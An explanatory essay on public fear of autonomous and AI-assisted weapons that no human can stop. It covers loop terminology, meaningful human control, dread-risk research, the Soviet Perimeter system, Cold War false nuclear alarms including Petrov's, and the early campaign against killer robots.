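# Public fear of AI that makes lethal decisions no human can stop: nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and the acceptance of AI in defence

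## What people fear about machines that decide to kill

In May 2022, a member of a British focus group on AI in defence said it was "really scary" to imagine somebody dropping a nuclear bomb with "no human intervention to stop it once it's set" (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, *Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence*, 2024). Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and the reading of satellite images to targeting and attack. Much of the public argument is about one part of it, autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Campaigners call them killer robots, and diplomats have debated limits on them for more than a decade.

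### Catastrophe, machine decision and the missing off switch

Taken literally, the focus-group remark describes a person dropping the bomb. The speaker then said that AI for defence could kill somebody and "could get it wrong", so they also had a machine's decision in mind. The fear combines a catastrophic harm, a decision made by a machine, and the absence of anyone who can stop what follows, though these often occur separately.

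When a president orders the launch of a ballistic missile, a human has made the decision, but nobody can call the missile back. A machine can also choose a target while a person keeps the ability to call off the attack. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission by itself while an operator supervises and can intervene, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Nor must a machine's choice lead to a catastrophe that ends a civilisation. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar emitters on its own, which may kill the radar's crew.

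The distinction matters because each part of the fear calls for a different remedy. A reliable abort command, which calls off an attack after activation or launch, would reassure someone who worries that nobody can stop the machine. It would do little for someone who objects on principle to machines deciding to kill, whatever the results. Someone who mainly fears catastrophe might accept autonomous weapons against tanks but want every computer kept away from nuclear weapons.

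Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and order a launch. Several parts of it can be automated. The Soviet Perimeter system, for instance, was meant to make retaliation possible even after an attack had killed the leadership. A machine can also contribute to a disaster much earlier in the process by raising a false alarm, which could lead the person formally in charge to order a launch in response to an attack that is not taking place.

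### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists describe a weapon by the part a person plays in finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it attacks without approval, and nobody can intervene in time.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this type, defines the Pentagon's terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets "without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of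 damage occur". Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. A weapon described only as "autonomous" may therefore have an operator who can stop it or may not, and poll respondents have to guess which is meant if the question doesn't explain the word.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does. Before the 2023 revision, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The department asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sends most proposed autonomous weapons to senior officials for approval before development and again before use.

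The labels also depend as much on orders as on engineering. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator makes the final call to engage or abort. So the drone was marketed as having an operator on the loop, but in practice it had one in the loop. That is reassuring about how the drone was used in 2023, but it also means a military could drop the approval step by changing its rules, with no visible change to the aircraft.

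Military uses of AI can also be classified by what the AI does rather than by who decides. Hadlington and colleagues use an existing scheme with three categories: support and sustainment, such as logistics; adversarial but non-kinetic uses, such as cyber defence and cyber attack; and adversarial kinetic uses, meaning uses in physical attack, which include both autonomous weapons and software that helps people identify targets. A targeting program is therefore kinetic even when a person checks its list and fires. People who tell an interviewer that AI should stay out of combat may or may not be thinking of such programs.

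### Meaningful control and automation bias

Article 36 (2016), the British organisation that coined the term "meaningful human control", starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. Meaningful human control therefore requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability that extends beyond the commander to the people who build and maintain the system.

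Critics object that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 accepts that the word is open to interpretation, but replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments agree on what the term requires. The United States prefers "appropriate", which has the same problem. In 2016 US diplomats described their standard as deliberately flexible, saying that the right level of judgement changes with the setting. This flexibility means that two governments can both promise human control and field very different weapons.

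The fire-button premise rests on a known human weakness called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator may approve a wrong target because the system flagged it, or miss a danger because the system did not. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) review work on human-machine interaction from the 1990s and note that people who monitor an automatic system instead of deciding for themselves can lose track of the situation, and then find it harder to step in when needed. Time pressure makes this worse, and armed forces work under a lot of it. The older research gives good reason to expect the effect but does not show how large it is in any particular weapon of 2026.

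This complicates the usual remedy of requiring a person to approve each attack. If that person has ten seconds per target and the machine has been right all morning, the approval may be little more than a formality, even though it satisfies the definition of "in the loop".

### When a person can stop the system

**Before activation.** The simplest way to stop a weapon is not to switch it on. To make that decision, a commander needs to know the purpose of the attack, the kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, the force it will use, and the civilians who may be nearby. The commander also needs time to weigh this information and the authority to refuse, but doesn't need a radio link. The information becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates after launch. Article 36 argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation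 always reduce human control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's own intentions may change.

After a weapon is activated and before it takes effect, stopping it means aborting the attack. Somebody must know what the weapon is doing, have a working link to it, have enough time for the command to arrive and take effect, and be allowed to give that command without first asking several superiors. The laws of war already assume something like this. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions calls on attackers to cancel or suspend an attack in certain circumstances, and the organisation Article 36 reads the rule as addressed to people, since machines do not apply law.

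The link to the operator is the weak point, since an enemy will try to jam it. One answer is to build the stopping rule into the weapon. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version had a narrower rule that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not pick new targets by themselves after losing communications. Such rules work without a link, but only in conditions that somebody anticipated.

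Speed raises a similar problem. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats at the UN weapons talks in Geneva, accept that "timely" intervention may mean anything from picoseconds to days. They would let another system or process intervene when a system acts faster than people can. That is sensible engineering, and an automatic cut-off may well prevent a disaster, but the focus-group participant wanted a human to intervene.

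Before anyone can stop a malfunctioning weapon, somebody has to recognise that its behaviour is wrong, which takes clear feedback from the system and training in what normal operation looks like. The weapon may go wrong on the way to its target, or an operator may learn of the fault only from a first mistaken strike. The other needs are the same as for an abort, but harder to meet. The Pentagon's list of causes of failure includes software errors, jamming, enemy cyber attacks, lost communications and unforeseen situations on the battlefield, and several of these can disable the off switch along with the weapon. Roff and Moyes therefore ask designers to plan for "graceful degradation", so that a broken system fails into a state that does no great harm. Authority can also be a difficulty, because few junior operators would want to order a defensive system shut down in the middle of an attack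 when they only suspect a fault.

Stopping a weapon late is more useful the more damage it would otherwise still do. If a group of drones misidentifies its first target, an operator who shuts it down at once may save the next twenty. After a nuclear warhead explodes, an operator can do nothing comparable. Nearly all the protection has to come before launch, from accurate warning, time to think and a person with the authority to say no.

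### Dread risk

People tend to fear a nuclear accident more than motorcycles, even though motorcycles kill more people in a typical year. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues began to study such differences between fear and death tolls in the 1970s. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked people to score 30 activities and technologies, giving the least risky a 10 and the rest scores in proportion, so that a 200 meant twenty times as risky. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

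The experts' scores closely followed the annual number of deaths, but the lay scores did so only moderately, partly because of how many deaths people imagined in a bad year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one for nuclear power, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official reactor safety study of the period had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

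The participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, including whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether science understands it, and whether it kills a few people at a time or many at once. Nuclear power was rated at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics. Because many of the ratings rose and fell together, the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated scores. They found that two dimensions accounted for the nine characteristics.

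Later work extended the method to 81 hazards and 15 characteristics. Slovic and Weber (2002), in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*, present the resulting map from Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). One axis is dread risk, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, frightening and unfair in how they distribute harm and benefit. The other is unknown risk, which is high for hazards that seem new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power had the highest dread scores. Nuclear war fell on the better-known side of the unknown axis, while fallout from nuclear weapons scored high on both axes.

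A hazard's score on the dread axis mattered most for what people wanted done about it. The higher the score, the riskier they judged the hazard and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Slovic and Weber attribute this to lay people meaning more by "risk" than deaths per year, rather than to simple ignorance. When asked to estimate annual deaths, lay people give figures somewhat like the technical ones.

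The 81 hazards did not include an autonomous weapon, so its place on the map has to be inferred. Lack of control is one of the traits that make up dread, and a weapon that nobody can stop has that trait by definition. If it controlled a nuclear arsenal, it would also have two other dread traits, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. AI would plausibly add novelty and poor understanding, which belong to the other axis. Slovic and Weber also observe that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause far more alarm than a deadly one in a familiar system, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. By that reasoning, a minor failure of a military AI could reduce public trust in it more than the casualties would suggest.

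### Polls, experiments and acceptance

Most of what we know about these fears on a national scale comes from surveys. In January 2026, for example, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for Jungherr and colleagues, asking about six uses of military AI that differed in lethality and human control. Such a survey shows how much support each use has and which attitudes occur together, but it is weaker evidence of causes. If people who distrust computers also oppose autonomous weapons, the distrust may cause the opposition, or a general dislike of war machines may cause both.

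A survey experiment deals with this by assigning people to groups at random. Suppose 1,000 people read about a drone strike that an operator can abort, and another 1,000 read the same story without the abort option. If 45 percent of the first group approve and 30 percent of the second, the missing option accounts for the 15-point gap, apart from sampling error, because the groups were otherwise alike. The gap is more informative than either percentage, since a different country, enemy or death toll in the story might have changed both. An answer to a paragraph on a screen also differs from a reaction to real footage on the news.

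Researchers also measure different things under similar names. Support is approval of a use. Tolerance is weaker, since a person may dislike a weapon but not enough to act against it. Acceptance is a willingness to let armed forces use the system, often on conditions. It shows in what people do as well as in their answers, for instance in how they vote or whether engineers agree to build the system. Political scientists speak of a "permissive consensus" when the public leaves a government free to act, which requires no enthusiasm. People can also withdraw their acceptance. Hadlington and colleagues cite the American bans on facial recognition, which followed a backlash over privacy and consent. With a single question about support, researchers would struggle to distinguish a respondent who would join such a backlash from one who dislikes the technology but would tolerate it.

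## The Cold War: automatic retaliation, false alarms and missiles that cannot be recalled

### The Doomsday Machine

In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described an imaginary weapon that nobody could stop. Air Force Magazine later reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn supposed that for about $10 billion the United States could bury a device able to destroy all human life and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over American territory, the computer would set off the device without any American having to decide to retaliate. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would therefore kill the Soviet population as well.

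Kahn did not want anyone to build it. Many people at the time thought of nuclear war as automatic and unstoppable, and the machine was an extreme version of that idea. Kahn thought that, barring coding errors, it would deter an attack extremely well, but that if deterrence failed it would kill too many people and kill them "too automatically". "There is no chance of human intervention, control, and final decision," he wrote, which is close to what the British focus-group participant said in 2022. He also objected to putting leaders in charge of the device, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the whole world.

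A Hudson Institute summary of the book lists six qualities that Kahn wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. It is hard to make a deterrent both inexorable and controllable, because the more certain the punishment is, the less anyone can do to stop it after a mistake.

### Why give up control?

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would often be senseless. If the Soviet Union had seized part of Western Europe, an American nuclear attack would have invited the destruction of American cities. If Soviet missiles had already destroyed those cities, retaliation would not have saved them. An enemy who expects the other side's leaders to recognise this before they retaliate may ignore the threat.

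The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can make such a threat believable by giving up some of its own freedom to back down. The usual example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies the same logic to automated nuclear launch, since a computer carries out its program whether or not the launch still makes sense. The tactic works only if the other driver sees the wheel go and still has time to turn, and if both drivers use it, they crash.

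An off switch would weaken the threat of automatic retaliation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attacker gains 10 units if nobody retaliates and loses 1,000 if somebody does, and call the chance of retaliation *p*. The attacker gains on average only if 10 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1,000 × *p*, so *p* must be below about 1 percent. A working machine that nobody can switch off puts *p* near 100 percent. If the machine has a switch, *p* depends on what a frightened leader does with it after the attack, when retaliation no longer protects anyone. An attacker who feels sure that the leader will switch the machine off has little to fear from it.

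The same calculation also weakens the case for a sealed machine, because the attacker in the example is deterred even if retaliation is only 2 percent likely. Schelling argued that a government can frighten an opponent by raising the risk of losing control, without giving up control completely. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". If two mountaineers are roped together, neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can edge towards the drop until the other gives in. The risk has to be real, however, and the public of both countries shares it. Interest in automated threats has continued since the Cold War. Two American writers proposed a "dead hand" for the United States in 2019, and Schwartz and Horowitz have tested automated threats in survey experiments.

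### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet planners feared a decapitating strike, an attack that would kill the leadership and cut its communications before anyone could order retaliation. Perimeter was their answer. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, and Schwartz and Horowitz between them describe most of how it was meant to work:

1. In peacetime, Soviet strategic weapons physically could not carry out a launch order. In a crisis the leadership could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for such an order and authorised a reserve command post to issue one if certain conditions held.
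2. Sensors for radiation, earth tremors and air pressure looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they registered one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a wiki article, adds that if the link held and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that living officials could order a counterattack themselves.
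4. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, past all the usual levels of command.
5. The officers could then launch command missiles, which carried radio transmitters and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles below.

*The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a test that Western satellites observed on 13 November 1984. A missile took off from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later a heavy intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western observers saw nothing unusual in the test.

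On this description, Perimeter had humans in the loop, since the leadership had to activate it and the bunker officers had to decide to launch. But the missile crews could no longer refuse, because the command missiles sent the order straight to the silos. The bunker officers would also have had little information beyond the system's own readings, and no superior to ask. If automation bias can affect an operator who has ten seconds per target, it could surely affect them.

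Accounts disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Smith's *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* treats it as the real counterpart of Kahn's device, with a computer at its centre. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) calls it a communication system and denies that it ever had an automatic response. In a slightly more cautious 2025 paper, he writes that nobody outside knows how much freedom the bunker officers had, but that the Soviet system never operated in a fully automatic mode.

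The best evidence for this is an internal Communist Party document from 1985. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that the proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He wanted the top command to activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". An official in his position is unlikely to have asked for a system his country already had. The document does not show what Soviet or Russian engineers did later, and official sources are little help. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, repeats an unconfirmed report that the system relies on artificial intelligence software. He also notes that in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter existed and was still on duty.

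Belyakov's notification matters because a secret commitment cannot deter an enemy. The driver in the game of chicken has to throw the wheel where the other driver can see it, yet the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years. Two men involved with the system told Wired magazine, in remarks quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that it was there to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his own death could wait when an alarm came in, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance. This is a plausible reason for the secrecy, though both men had cause to present their work as a safety measure. If they were right, partial automation gave leaders more time to use their judgement.

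### Why nobody can call back a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight. Its warheads then coast through space on a path that depends on their speed and direction when the engines stop, and nobody can turn them round.

Destroying a missile in flight would be possible in principle. Test missiles carry a radio receiver and explosives so that safety officers can blow up one that strays off course. Operational nuclear missiles have no such system. Military planners have feared that an enemy who stole or imitated the signal could destroy a whole retaliatory strike in flight, and that even the possibility would weaken deterrence. Physics is therefore only part of the reason a launched missile cannot be stopped. It is also a choice, made for much the same reason that Kahn's machine had no off switch.

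That leaves only the few minutes before launch. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), put the flight of a Soviet intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. Satellites should detect the heat of the engines shortly after launch, and radars should pick up the missiles several minutes later. Officers at several command posts then compare their data and decide whether to wake the president. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote in his memoir that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate (quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). The launch crews must then receive the order, check that it is genuine and fire before the enemy's warheads arrive.

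Missiles launched from submarines close to the coast leave even less time to respond. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes how William Odom, a White House military aide, heard one night that a warning system had detected a missile from a submarine off Oregon. The alarm was false, but he said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

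This deadline applies only to a country that plans to launch before the enemy's warheads land. Podvig explains that Soviet planners considered such a policy in the late 1960s but chose instead to absorb the first explosions and retaliate with whatever survived. Even after the preliminary command, the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil. In the 1980s the Soviet Union moved towards launching while an attack was still under way, but this too depended on detecting detonations. Russian doctrine has mentioned launching on warning since 2020, though Podvig doubts that this has become the preferred option.

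Bombers, unlike missiles, can be recalled. They take hours to reach their targets and their crews can receive new orders, so a commander can send them up early to save them from destruction on the ground and call them back if the warning proves false. American bomber crews on alert had to turn back at a set point unless they received a further order to attack. A bomber force can react to a doubtful warning without starting a war, provided that the radio works and the crews obey.

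### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Technicians had been testing the computers with software that simulated such an attack, and its data had somehow reached the live displays. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Land-based missile crews went to their highest alert, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

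Officers who checked the satellites and radars found that they had detected no launches, so the warning was false. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, this check came six minutes after the alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way.

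Gates gives a more dramatic account in his memoir. Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. He had not woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and published it in 1996, and his numbers do not match the 1,400 missiles that, according to a later National Security Archive publication, appeared on the screens. The details are therefore less certain than the fact that the alarm happened.

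Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's investigators were less sure. Hartinger (1980), the general in command, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD built a separate test centre to keep simulations away from the live system. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

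The next failure came from a computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the format of a real attack warning, but with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs what followed almost minute by minute.

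At 2:25 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, the display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles launched from submarines. Officers at the command posts conferred, and at 2:49 they escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

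Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines and kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

Hart and Goldwater found this reassuring on the whole. They reported that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts had different numbers. In their view, the electronics failed, people corrected the error, and the country was in no way close to nuclear war. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. In 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that American forces "came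 uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Podvig disputes the senators' reassuring claim that everybody knew within minutes that the data were false, because officers still called a higher-level conference 24 minutes into the alarm. He says they were following checklists that had no option for a display nobody trusted, and concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". That goes a little far, since the officers did nothing irreversible. But they could hold back because they had a second display, fed directly by satellites and radars, to compare with the faulty one. The procedure also took longer to finish than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. NORAD afterwards changed the message format, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare the two sources, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.

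### Stanislav Petrov and the odds of a real attack

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The system had entered service only nine months earlier. Its computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the total as five. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically.

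Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm the launches, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year and that the United States would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and he knew that the new system was unreliable. An official investigation later found that the software had misread the satellite's signals in difficult lighting.

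Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov saved the world exaggerates the danger. Several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and the most the leadership could have done was send the preliminary command and wait for explosions. Petrov's report was correct and useful, but a mistaken one would probably not have started a war.

According to Ryabikhin, the designers of the satellite system planned a visual channel so that an operator could help to evaluate a warning, but they later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists wrote and constantly improved the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be emotional. That is a fair argument for routine cases, but Petrov had a sense of what an American attack would look like, which the algorithm lacked.

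Other Soviet officers also doubted machines. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed. But officers were not always quick to doubt an alarm. In January 1978 a radar unit ran a training program without telling its superiors, and the army's command centre called off the resulting alarm only about seven minutes before the supposed missiles from China were due to land.

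The officers' doubts made statistical sense, because real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Take an illustrative system with these properties, none of them an estimate of a real one:

- On any given day the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000,000.
- If an attack comes, the system detects it 99 percent of the time.
- On a day without an attack, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000.

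Over a million days, there would be on average one attack, which the system would have a 99 percent chance of detecting, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100), or about 1 percent. A leader who launched because of an alarm alone would be wrong about 99 times out of 100, even though the system is "99 percent accurate" in the sense that it detects 99 percent of attacks.

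If a second system of the same quality also reports an attack, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance that the attack is real rises from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. The United States therefore wanted both satellites and radars to confirm a launch. But two screens that show the output of one faulty computer count as only one report, even if many officers see them.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting odds. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 1,000, the first alarm alone would be about 91 percent likely to be real. Officers would then have good reason to take an alarm more seriously, and a false one would be far more dangerous. Nobody knows the true starting odds, so Petrov could not have used a formula to decide what to do.

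The made-up system also gives fewer false alarms than the real one did. It gives about one in 27 years, whereas Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980. A decaying rocket body, the simulated attack and the faulty chip caused three of them, and a real Soviet training launch caused the fourth. Officers also held 78 lower-level conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Frequent false alarms make operators sceptical, which protects against a mistaken launch, but they may also lead to what Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, called a "complacency" about handling them.

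### What the public heard

In February 1971, an operator at NORAD's mountain headquarters used the wrong tape and sent American broadcasters a genuine-looking order to announce a national emergency. Erin Blakemore recounts on History.com that the authorities failed six times to cancel it and needed more than 40 minutes to find the right code word. People were angry, and some asked whether a similar human error could launch nuclear weapons. After the false alarms of 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers could see American forces going on alert, raise their own alert in response, and so begin a chain reaction. An official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

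Polls from the period show widespread fear of nuclear war. In 1984 the Public Agenda Foundation, an American research group, found that 38 percent of Americans thought an all-out nuclear war was likely within ten years. About two-thirds agreed that if both sides kept building missiles instead of negotiating, it was only a matter of time before somebody used them. These questions did not distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack, or a computer's mistake from a person's, so the answers are weak evidence that people feared machines in particular.

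In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The president recalls most of them, but one has a damaged radio and flies on. The Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will go off if a bomb falls or if anyone tries to disarm it, but has not yet announced it, so it has deterred nobody. The people in the war room cannot stop the remaining bomber or the automatic retaliation it sets off.

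*WarGames* (1983) begins with a drill in which some American missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys, and the military replaces them with a computer. A teenager breaks into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game, and the machine begins to prepare a real launch. The staff cannot unplug it, because the computers in the missile silos would treat losing contact as a sign that an enemy had destroyed headquarters, and would launch. The computer then plays noughts and crosses against itself, finds that neither side can win, runs through its nuclear war plans with the same result, and stops. Few viewers could have known that Soviet engineers were then working on Perimeter, in which a loss of contact with headquarters would also count as evidence that the leadership was gone.

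## 2012 to 2016: the campaign against killer robots and the first surveys

### How autonomous weapons became a public issue

During the Cold War, people feared the warning computers and automatic launchers attached to nuclear arsenals. By the late 2000s armed forces were flying armed drones by remote control, and some engineers and philosophers began to worry about a drone or ground robot that would choose whom to kill. A group of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called on governments to ban such weapons before acquiring any.

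The US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons the same month. The directive included a rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators, but it did not ban autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2016) notes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that Human Rights Watch defined autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon did, so the two sides were arguing about largely the same weapons.

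The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began on the steps of Parliament in London in April 2013. Within months it had more than 30 member organisations and the backing of Jody Williams, a Nobel laureate known for her work against landmines, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* A decade later, Heller (2023) put the number of supporting organisations at more than 200. Governments discussed the weapons in informal UN talks in Geneva. In 2015, an open letter against them, signed by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, brought the issue to a much wider audience.

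Most of the weapons that campaigners wanted to ban did not exist yet. The main exceptions were the Harpy drone and the guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. An operator normally picks the guns' targets, but when too many missiles arrive at once, the operator can turn on an automatic mode in which the computer selects targets and fires. The operator can stop it with an override switch. More than two dozen armed forces had such guns, and Horowitz observes that countries had used them for decades without opposition. But the guns shoot at missiles and aircraft, and an operator stands by, so the lack of opposition is weak evidence of how people would react to a drone that hunts insurgents.

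### Four objections and the replies

Campaigners doubted that a machine could tell a fighter from a civilian, or recognise that a soldier putting down a rifle is about to surrender. A human soldier might hold fire out of judgement or pity, but a machine would carry out its program, and programs tend to fail in conditions their designers did not foresee. Some analysts also feared that two countries' autonomous weapons might react to each other in ways neither had planned, as trading algorithms did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

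Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who researched the subject with US Army funding, replied that such weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of rage, revenge or exhaustion. A machine feels none of these, so it might obey the laws of war better than a person does. Horowitz adds that armed forces have their own reason to avoid unpredictable weapons, which would be bad at completing missions. Nobody could test Arkin's claim at the time, because the machines did not exist. The claim also depends on the program being right. The Harpy follows its program and will destroy an enemy radar whether it is on a military base or the roof of a school. A software fault can also do more damage than one exhausted soldier's mistakes, because it is present in every copy of the weapon.

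The philosopher Robert Sparrow had published a different objection in 2007. Suppose a commander sends a robot to clear a building of insurgents and it kills the civilians inside. The programmer may never have imagined the situation, and an autonomous machine is supposed to act without detailed instructions. The commander could not reasonably have predicted what it did. Nobody can meaningfully punish the robot. Sparrow concluded that no one can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, a problem later writers call a responsibility gap. Since a just war requires somebody to answer for such deaths, he argued, armies should not use these weapons.

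The best reply is that the robot is a tool, and that whoever activates it must make sure, as far as anyone can predict, that it will behave acceptably. The law could hold commanders responsible for a robot's unlawful acts, much as it generally holds them responsible for their troops' crimes. Horowitz admits that this would be unfair to a commander who was not to blame for a malfunction, but he thinks it would discourage officers from using weapons they did not trust. He also points out that nobody was personally held to account when an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and asks why autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard.

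The Patriot case shows that armies already tolerate such gaps in responsibility, but not that they should. A rule that commanders are always liable would settle whom a court can punish, but not whether that person deserves it, which is Sparrow's concern. His argument has little force against the Harpy, because the person who launches it knows roughly what it will do, but it is much stronger against a machine that roams a city for days.

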